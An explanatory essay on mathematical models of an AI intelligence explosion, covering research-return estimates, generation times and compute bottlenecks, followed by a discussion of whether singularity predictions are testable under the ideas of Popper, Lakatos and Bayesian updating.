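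The equation also covers some cases from the older debate. In Bostrom's steepest scenario, where recalcitrance falls, r is 2, and in Benthall's scenario, where recalcitrance rises, r is 0.

### Where the exponent comes from

Recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe research by people:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 62 percent faster. The exponent β (beta), above zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and a β of 0.5, doubling A makes progress only 41 percent faster, so percentage growth falls.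 In this model, a fixed workforce cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to the growing number of researchers.

AI changes the result because better software can supply more researchers. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the derivation. Suppose that AI can do research as well as a person, and let A be its computational efficiency. The number of AI researchers is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L gives

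dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away if λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers speed up progress more than the increasing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. If λ is 0.7, r is 1.2 when β is 0.5 and 0.8 when β is 0.9.

Ord points out that this is strictly a model of a labour explosion, because a rise in A means more copies of an AI researcher, not cleverer ones. He treats the model as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

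The model also assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are, so going from one million to two million speeds up research by the same proportion as going from one to two. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because researchers can divide a problem into only so many useful tasks at once. Its author still thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff suspected, by contrast, that a single large machine with ten times the capacity might produce far more than ten times the science, because its parts could share all their information almost instantly. That would put λ above 1, at least for a while.

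### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

If the equation uses a power of A, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of formula and does not hold for feedback in general.

He replaces kA^r with an unspecified function, so that dA/dt = f(A). Growth is super-exponential if the growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually rises above every fixed level. A singularity requires more than this. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

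t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay above zero, so that A never stops growing. The integral is exactly 4 for the curve with r = 1.25, which matches the four years in the table, and it is infinite for exponential growth.

The function A log A lies between the two. With it, A's relative growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is also infinite, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. Functions such as A log A log(log A) make A grow faster still, but it remains finite at every point in time.

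AI research could follow such a curve if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of A, because they learn from one another's work. Ord notes that Kurzweil suggested the same formula in 2003 for the double exponential growth he believes in. But only a narrow range of functions behaves this way. Squaring the logarithm in A log A produces a singularity, while a little duplicated effort can reduce growth to exponential or slower. Ord says he would treat the case as a footnote if feedback really were continuous.

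### Generation time

Real feedback comes in steps because each trip around the loop takes time. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the volume rises in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, the time sound takes to travel that distance. A trip around an AI feedback loop can take months or years, because an improved design has little effect on research until someone builds and trains a system that uses it.

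Ord therefore gives each generation its own step, in which the new A equals the old A plus f(A). If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after one year in the continuous equation. If each generation takes a year, A is only 2 by then, and it reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over the next four years. There can be no singularity if generations have a fixed or minimum length, because a finite number of finite steps always ends at a finite number, however steeply the gains rise.

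The only way around this is for generations to keep getting shorter. Ord proves that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A, one per generation, add up to infinity.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps in a finite time. It ensures that infinitely many generations occur before a definite date. The second, the boundlessness condition, ensures that those generations together take A past every level. Satisfying one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other.

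For example, suppose that the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The generations keep getting shorter, but their total length has no limit, so there would be no singularity even if each one multiplied A by 2^A. Now suppose that generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less. The total is about 101 years, and A reaches infinity by then even if generation n adds only 1/n to it. A singularity therefore depends much more on how quickly generations shorten than on how much each one achieves.

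A rising growth rate is therefore not enough to show that a singularity is coming. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential, but A would still be finite on every date. A shrinking doubling time is not enough either, because A can double faster and faster if each generation brings a larger gain than the last, even when all generations take equally long.

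In 1985, Solomonoff modelled progress in shorter and shorter steps. The price of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that the rate of decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. As computing became cheaper, the same money would buy more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still. In his equations, the scientific community becomes infinitely large after about four and a half, eleven or twenty-one and a half years, depending on how much people spend on the machines.

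Ord reduces the idea to a simpler series. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

Each generation brings another doubling, so the gains have no limit. Both conditions hold, so there is a singularity at year 4. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed does not have to double each time. It is enough if generation n is n² times as fast as the first. If it is only n times as fast, the generation times again add up without limit.

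Suppose that no generation can take less than three months, because someone has to manufacture chips or train a model. The first four doublings finish at years 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, as before. The fifth would have taken about six and a half weeks but now takes three months, so it finishes at year 4. The original series reaches infinity at that point, but with the minimum, computers are only 32 times as fast as at the start. Growth is then exponential, with speed doubling every three months to reach 512 times the starting speed at year 5 and about 8,000 times at year 6. If the minimum were one day, computers would be about 2,000 times as fast at year 4, and their speed would then double every day. Any minimum generation time rules out a singularity, but growth may still be extremely fast.

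Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum length for a generation. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, while developing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but that software is a small part of the system, so the gains would probably run out soon if nothing else changed. He considers it plausible that progress would begin as exponential growth at the speed of human research, then become super-exponential as AI takes over the work and generations shorten. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth would be exponential again at a much higher rate, and it would finally level off as AI approaches some limit.

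Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about shortening the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suggest that if better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could use part of the gain to train a model in a third of the time and the rest to make it larger. They argue that if each training run were somewhat shorter than the last, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. Whether there would be a true singularity depends on how the times shrink. If each run took 10 percent less time than the one before, the total time for an endless series of runs would be finite. But if the runs took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total would grow without limit.

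*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a separate model in which cycle length also becomes the limit once research is fast enough. In this model, improvements that spread between organisations can make AI development as a whole self-amplifying even if no single organisation is.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers cannot confidently measure λ and β separately, so they usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research behind it doubles. Some papers also call this ratio r, which is confusing. The ratio is above 1 exactly when the returns exponent is above 1, but the two numbers differ. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2.

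Forethought explains the threshold with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers, and a certain number of papers doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the number of researchers becomes infinite after eight months. The threshold is where each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers writing them has also doubled.

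Growth that fizzles can still be fast. If the first doubling of software takes a month and the ratio is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. If the ratio is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months.

To estimate the ratio from past data, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which they often approximate by the number of researchers. Forethought collects central estimates for several fields, most of them from the research group Epoch AI.

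| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, where the uncertainty range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure in the table is very rough. They got it by dividing a 28 percent annual improvement in a typical algorithm by growth of about 7 percent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

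They then adjust for what the data leave out. Most of the estimates measure only how much computing power a fixed task requires, which omits the new abilities that software progress gives AI and the improvements that developers add after the main training. Each omission might double the ratio, so they put it between 1 and 4. But researchers had growing computing power for experiments when they made the past improvements, and in an explosion driven by software alone that power would stay fixed, so they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2. These adjustments are informed guesses, and they are larger than the distance between most of the measurements and 1, so the data alone do not show whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

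Later work has not moved the estimate far from 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from a second 2025 paper by Davidson and a co-author. A study of language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill in the same year gives 1.9. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It divides the logarithmic growth rate of AI systems' efficiency, which rose about 2.5-fold a year, by that of leading AI companies' staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year.

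Tadepalli also objects to how the standard model counts researchers. If only their total output matters, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion requires enough of both. The tasks that still need people limit the pace of research if only efficiency improves, while improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks.

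Tadepalli estimates capability returns by combining the growing length of tasks that AI can complete with data on how long research tasks take people. The estimate is 3.45, well above the required 1, though the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published evidence, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Explosions occur in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. The one direct measurement of the relevant efficiency, based on the cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, shows faster progress than the pooled figure. Used alone, it would raise the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to about 1.36, but it covers few models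 and a short period.

All these figures concern software alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between different fields of research, and between research and the economic output that pays for it. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65 percent for the loop that improves chip technology and 80 percent for the loop that expands chip production. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration also have the longest delays.

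Other researchers read the same evidence cautiously. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns to software research may be high enough for runaway growth. It finds the evidence inconclusive but considers the possibility reason enough to prepare. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes experts' disagreement to flawed data and models, and argues that new experiments would do more to resolve it.

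### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

The derivation of r does not account for the possibility that experiments need so much computing power that they become a bottleneck. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers can make up for scarce computing power by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of computing power eventually limits research however many researchers there are.

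In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that if the two inputs are substitutes, an explosion requires λ to be greater than β, as before. If they are complements, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

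The elasticity estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during this period. If the two inputs are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more computing power per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58, which makes an explosion look possible.

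The second version of the analysis assumes that a useful experiment must be roughly as large as the most advanced models, so each experiment needs more computing power as those models grow. The relevant quantity is then the number of such experiments a company can afford. Their price rose faster than wages, but companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that their researchers could not do without it. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

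The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant over time, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. If the first version described research correctly, accounting for the size of the training runs should not change the result, but it changes it completely. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources.

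The disagreement is over whether small experiments can replace large ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, and that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu allow for the first point in their second model, but it does not change their conclusion. Learning from experiments a thousand times smaller lets researchers run a thousand times as many, but this is a one-time gain. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. More efficient algorithms do not help in the second model either, because they also increase the size of the most advanced models, which the experiments have to match.

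Tadepalli's simulations include the computing power that runs AI researchers but leave out what experiments and training require, so the 49 percent figure depends on neither becoming a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks and find that an explosion still occurs if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough.

### What the models are for

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. If a model reaches infinity at some date, it must stop being accurate before then, and physicists often treat singularities in their own equations the same way. Forethought likewise expects the returns to research to fall to zero as software approaches the limit of what a fixed amount of hardware can do.

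The models are still useful if they describe part of the path well. Suppose r is 1.25 until A reaches 256 and then drops below 1. There is no singularity, but A has grown 256-fold in three years, compared with 20-fold under exponential growth from the same start. Solomonoff used his equations in this way. He thought infinity was "a bit high", but he considered it very likely that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold within the eleven years allowed by one of his scenarios. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines such an explosion as AI compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less, which doesn't require infinite growth.

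The models are much less reliable for predicting whether a particular process will run away. The blow-up condition depends on how f(A) behaves as A goes to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can neither establish nor exclude a singularity unless one assumes a formula for f. Ord would count returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also want to know whether the returns are rising or falling, and how far generation times can shrink. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing exactly how quickly AI systems are becoming more efficient would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

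## Whether the claim can be tested

Critics often object that the singularity can't be tested. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, complains that without clear criteria for runaway AI, "there's no way to ever declare specific predictions to be incorrect". The software tester James Bach (2007), in *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It*, refused to take the idea seriously until he saw "a workable test plan". They are right about some versions of the claim and wrong about others, and changing a few words can determine whether a version is testable.

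### Four sentences

The usual standard for testability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper (1957), in *Science*, compared two theories that had excited students in Vienna in 1919. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the Sun during an eclipse would appear slightly out of place. If astronomers had found no shift, the theory would have been wrong. The psychologist Alfred Adler explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, and no behaviour could count against his theory. On this theory, a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one both need to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue.

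Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He thought unfalsifiable ideas could still be valuable, and that much of what Adler and Freud wrote might one day become part of a testable psychology.

*"There will be a singularity"* fails Popper's standard of falsifiability. If it hasn't happened yet, a believer can always say it will happen later. The end of civilisation would refute the claim, but nobody would be left to observe this. The forum thread *Karl Popper – Summoning Demons* (Pelle, 2019) reproduces a passage in which Popper discusses a claim of the same form, that some sequence of Latin verses, recited in the right way at the right time and place, makes the Devil appear. One success would prove that claim, but no number of failures could refute it, because an untried recitation might still work.

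The claim "There will be a singularity by 2045" can be falsified, but only by waiting until then, and only if its supporters keep to the original wording. Popper thought that some early Marxist predictions about the coming revolution were testable and turned out false, and that Marx's followers then saved the theory by reinterpreting it. A believer in the singularity could likewise move the date, or keep the date and change the event, as Kurzweil did between his two books.

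"If AI does all AI research, progress will accelerate without further human help" is a conditional claim, so its truth doesn't depend on whether or when AI takes over the research. Once a company reaches that point, people can measure whether progress speeds up, and a slowdown would refute the claim. A clear test would need to specify whether "all AI research" includes designing chips, and the baseline and period for measuring acceleration. Adding Chalmers's qualifier "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing prevents the acceleration, would make the claim more likely to be true but harder to test, because a supporter could blame any slowdown on a defeater.

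*"There will never be a singularity"* is also falsifiable, because a singularity would refute it. By Popper's standard, this denial has a better form than the undated belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry explains that he regarded scientific laws as prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, implies that there are no perpetual motion machines. But it also rules out countless smaller things that people can check in a laboratory. The denial of a singularity rules out one event, so only that event could count against it.

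Confident denials can rest on little evidence. Logan and Braga (2020), in *AI and the Singularity*, conclude that AI by itself "will never entirely replace human intelligence". Their main evidence is an episode in which software missed a signal from two merging neutron stars and a physicist found it by checking the data himself, which shows a limitation of one program. Such denials can also turn out to be wrong. In 1928, fourteen years before the first nuclear reactor started up, the physicist Robert Millikan said that atomic energy might be enough to supply a few popcorn sellers (quoted in The Philosopher).

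Other sceptical claims are as untestable as the belief that a singularity will happen at some unspecified date. "It will level off eventually" would be true whether AI stopped improving next month or after becoming a million times more capable. Most believers accept it too, because they expect physics to set a limit. Bach predicted that technology would run into a "complexity barrier", where the resources needed to keep complicated systems working approach infinity, but he didn't say when. One of his readers told him to think fifty, a hundred or a thousand years ahead, which is also too vague to check. A sceptic could make a testable claim by predicting, for example, that AI will stop improving before it can do AI research without people.

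### Vague outcomes and missing precedents

A predicted date is of little use unless people agree on what is supposed to happen by then. If someone predicts that AI will have transformed society by 2045, two people could look at the world that year and disagree about whether the prediction came true. Popper called it a soothsayer's trick to predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail.

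An operational definition makes the claim testable, but the more precise the definition, the more likely it is to leave out whatever made people care about the claim. For example, "An AI company employs no human researchers for a year" is easy to check, but it isn't what Vinge or Kurzweil meant by the singularity. A company could meet that definition while its progress slowed down.

The claim is also hard to test because there is no earlier case to study. The blog Farnam Street quotes Popper's example of someone who has only ever observed one caterpillar. However carefully they watch it, they can't learn that it will turn into a butterfly. Human technological history is also a single process, and nobody has seen how it continues after machines take over research. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, counts "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years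 since Good described one.

People can sometimes predict an event that has never happened by studying its parts. Nobody had produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction before Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in 1942. The team built the reactor in layers, measured how the number of neutrons changed as it grew, and calculated in advance how large it had to be. AI research offers similar opportunities for measurement, since each new model can help build the next, and several companies are repeating this process separately. The comparison is limited because Fermi had a well-tested theory of how neutrons behave, while nobody has an equally good theory of how research produces better AI.

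### No agreed scale of intelligence

To say that intelligence is accelerating, one needs a way to measure it. Ord distinguishes two problems, one of which is that researchers disagree about what to measure. Most AI tests measure what a system can do, but the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. A system that mastered a thousand skills after reading most of the internet might score very well on most tests but poorly by Chollet's standard. Even people who agree to measure skills must decide how much weight to give each one.

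The other problem is how to assign numbers to progress. Two researchers could rank every AI system in the same order and still disagree about whether progress is speeding up. If a system makes a tenth as many mistakes each year as the year before, the yearly gains shrink when measured by the percentage of tasks it gets right, but grow when measured by the average number of tasks per mistake.

| Year | Tasks per mistake | Logarithm of tasks per mistake | Tasks completed correctly |
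|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 99% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 4 | 99.99% |

All three columns describe the same system. The number of tasks per mistake grows exponentially, while its logarithm goes up by one each year, which makes a straight line on a graph. The percentage of correct answers rises by 9 points, then 0.9, then 0.09, which looks as if the technology is nearing its limit.

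A test score with a maximum of 100 percent can't show an intelligence explosion, and this weakens El Louadi's argument for diminishing returns. He notes that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But a smaller gain in points can be a larger improvement, because a model that goes from 50 to 66.1 percent eliminates 32 percent of its mistakes, while one that goes from 90 to 93.6 percent eliminates 36 percent. The rise in spending is better evidence for his argument, because it shows that progress has required much more effort.

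El Louadi also presents a smooth curve of AI progress as evidence that no explosion has begun. He calculated the curve from the growth in computing power, using a formula that assumes a smooth relationship between computing power and performance. The curve could not have shown a sudden acceleration even if one had occurred, so by Popper's standard it isn't a test.

Measures without a maximum can mislead in the opposite direction. If a system stopped making mistakes, its number of tasks per mistake would become infinite, but its score would only reach 100 percent. Ord compares this to the equations for a black hole that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916, which went to infinity both at the centre and at the boundary, called the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the event horizon was an artefact of his coordinates, while the one at the centre remained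 whatever coordinates they chose.

Ord applies the same caution to the time horizons measured by METR, an evaluation organisation. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. The system could still be worse than people at learning from experience or having original ideas.

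If a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm, so switching between the two doesn't change whether there is a finite-time singularity. It can change whether growth is super-exponential. In Ord's example of a measure that grows by 10, 20 and then 30 percent a month, the percentage growth keeps rising, but the percentage growth of its logarithm falls. Anyone who predicts acceleration without expecting a literal infinity therefore has to say which measure will accelerate.

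One way around the problem is to compare times. If human researchers would have needed ten years to get from one model to another, and AI does it in one, then AI has made that step ten times faster, however the two models are scored. But nobody can observe how long people would have taken without AI, so researchers have to estimate it. Comparing this year's progress with last year's avoids that estimate but brings back the problem of scale, because someone has to decide whether the two years' improvements were equally large.

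### Would people notice?

A singularity might also be hard to recognise while it was happening. According to a passage, apparently Kurzweil's, in Philosophy Portal's *Technological Singularity as Idea*, the break in progress exists only for people looking ahead. To people living through it, each year might look like a somewhat faster version of the last.

Graphs don't settle whether the singularity has begun. One of Bach's readers pointed out that the "elbow" of an exponential curve, where it seems to turn sharply upwards, depends on the scale of the graph, so people in the Middle Ages could have drawn one with the elbow in their own time. The same reader added that, by some definitions of intelligence, the singularity had already passed unnoticed. If so, a claim that it has begun is no more testable than a prediction that it will come, unless the speaker says what would show that it hasn't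 begun.

People inside the process could still keep records and check whether the time between comparable advances was shrinking. They could also test Vinge's idea of an event horizon by comparing forecasts with outcomes. If the future is becoming less predictable, five-year forecasts on similar questions should become less accurate. Better forecasting methods might hide the effect, so the forecasts compared would all have to use the same methods.

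### Popper's case against prophecy

Popper had a broader reason to distrust predictions like Kurzweil's. He rejected "historicism", his word for the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed destination, so that a social science could predict revolutions as astronomers predict eclipses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and that human society is neither.

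He also accused historicists of confusing trends with laws, and gave technical progress as an example of a trend. A law holds everywhere, while a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. Kurzweil calls his extrapolation "the law of accelerating returns", which makes him an obvious target for this criticism. In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone (2017) objects to futurists' claim that such predictions are scientific, not to the predictions themselves.

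The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out Popper's main argument that nobody can. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by scientific methods, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, anyone in 1957 who knew exactly how the internet would work would already have made the discovery. Popper believed he could prove that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

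This argument applies especially well to the singularity, because future discoveries are supposed to cause it. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper contrasted prophecy with technological prediction, which tells people how to achieve a result. An article from the Mises Institute summarises prophecy as "A will happen" and technological prediction as "if you want A, do B". Silcox's *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places the singularity on the border between the two. Human engineering would produce it, so it is a subject for technological prediction, but many writers also treat it as the natural outcome of history and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason. Silcox thinks that imagining life among more intelligent machines calls for even more scepticism about understanding history than Popper had.

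Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee what superhuman minds will discover is close to Popper's own view. But Vinge also predicted that such minds would arrive, probably by 2030, which is the kind of prediction Popper rejected.

Popper's argument is stronger against singularity predictions about what people or machines will discover than against those about the rate of discovery. A publisher can estimate how many novels will appear next year without knowing their plots, and for decades chip companies used Moore's law to plan for chips they didn't yet know how to build. Popper could reply that these are trends and may stop. That is a good reason to ask what keeps a trend going and to measure whether it is weakening, but it doesn't make every estimate worthless.

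Popper also accepted that social scientists can test predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. The conditional claim about automated AI research has this form. Popper might still have been suspicious of it because it concerns the growth of knowledge, though only the pace of that growth. Horner goes further in *Googling the Future*, arguing that the only rational response to futurism is profound scepticism, because the problems of forecasting go beyond poor technique and evidence. If he is right, we should be equally sceptical of confident forecasts that there will be no runaway AI.

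### Research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's standard was too simple even for physics. In the nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. Two astronomers, Adams and Le Verrier, assumed the theory was right and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to explain the difference. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune there. Lakatos thought that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or an obstruction and kept Newton's theory.

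In Lakatos's account, scientists surround a central theory with a "protective belt" of secondary assumptions and adjust these when a prediction fails. This can be reasonable for a while. Lakatos judged a research programme by whether it keeps predicting new facts or only explains away its failures. Le Verrier, for example, kept Newton's theory and tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit by predicting another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit without it.

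The central idea of the singularity programme is that intelligence can produce more intelligence at a rising pace. Supporters can revise their assumptions about dates, rates of hardware progress and particular methods, such as brain simulation, without giving up that idea. A missed date therefore doesn't refute it, just as a failed search for Neptune wouldn't have refuted Newton's theory of gravity. But if supporters responded to every missed date by choosing a later one and predicted nothing else, the programme would resemble the search for Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit and never found. Successful predictions about intermediate steps, such as how much AI speeds up research at a given level of ability, would count in its favour. Sceptics weaken their own programme if they keep naming things that AI will never do and replacing them after AI does them.

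Lakatos's account is more realistic than relying on a single decisive test, but it gives no clear point at which to abandon an idea, so supporters can always ask for more time.

### Updating a probability

With Bayesian updating, one can assess a claim without having to accept or reject it. One starts with a prior probability that the claim is true, then revises it according to how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

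Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a prior probability of 20 percent. A measurement then produces a result that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true, say 60 percent rather than 30 percent. Out of 100 imagined worlds, the hypothesis is true in 20, and the result appears in 12 of those. It is false in the other 80, and the result appears in 24 of those. The hypothesis is therefore true in 12 of the 36 worlds where the result appears, so its probability is now 33 percent.

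A second independent result of the same strength would raise the probability of the hypothesis to 50 percent. A second analysis of the same data would add much less, because it would probably give the same answer whether or not the hypothesis was true. Someone with a prior of 2 percent, perhaps because they shared Thorstad's view that the hypothesis is implausible on its face, would reach only about 4 percent after the first result. They would need six such results in total to get above 50 percent.

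El Louadi argues that sixty years without an explosion should make people more sceptical of near-term catastrophe. This is the right kind of argument, but its strength depends on the hypothesis being tested. If an explosion requires AI that can do most AI research, nobody should have expected one in 1975 or 2005, and the long wait is only weak evidence against it. Suppose sixty years without an explosion had a 95 percent chance if the hypothesis were true and were certain if it were false. A prior probability of 20 percent would then fall only to 19 percent.

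He reports more relevant evidence from self-improvement experiments, which produced modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off. If that outcome were twice as likely without a coming explosion as with one, a 20 percent probability of an explosion would fall to 11 percent. His survey ended in November 2025, so it doesn't include the 2026 measurements of faster AI research, which could raise the probability.

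With this method, evidence can change even the belief that a singularity will happen at some unspecified time, provided that the believer spreads the probability over time. For example, someone might give a 50 percent chance to a singularity by 2045, 30 percent to a later one and 20 percent to none. If 2045 passes without one, the last two possibilities remain in a ratio of 3 to 2, so the probability that a singularity will ever happen falls from 80 to 60 percent. A believer who refuses to give any dates never has to make this revision.

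Bayesian updating doesn't determine how strong a piece of evidence is. Ord counts high returns to research as only limited evidence for an explosion, and another researcher might treat the same figure as strong evidence. If each puts a number on the strength of the evidence, they can at least see where they disagree. Stating that number before the result comes in also prevents people from deciding afterwards that the result was what they had expected. Popper insisted on risky predictions for a similar reason. However, he rejected probability as a measure of a theory's merit, because the most informative claims are usually the least probable. For example, the claim that a singularity will happen by 2045 is much more informative than the claim that it will happen eventually, but it is less likely to be true.

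### From hypothesis to forecast

In 2019 Logan and Braga introduced a collection of essays on the singularity by saying that they rested largely on their authors' opinions, and that no conclusion was possible. This is a fair description of a philosophical hypothesis, which people can examine for consistency and plausibility but can't yet score. To turn it into a forecast that others can check, and learn from, someone has to supply five things:

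- a defined outcome, so that people know what is supposed to happen;
- a date, so that the forecast can fail;
- a probability, so that others can compare it with rival forecasts;
- a resolution rule, which says who decides and on what evidence;
- a model with estimated parameters, which gives people something to test before the date.

For example, a forecaster might give a 25 percent chance that, by the end of 2030, three named evaluators will certify that AI has done all the research at a leading AI company for a year, and that a stated measure of progress rose at least twice as fast as in the year before. The forecaster would also publish the estimates of research returns and generation times behind that figure. The forecast could be scored without these estimates, but nobody could tell whether a correct forecast was skill or luck.

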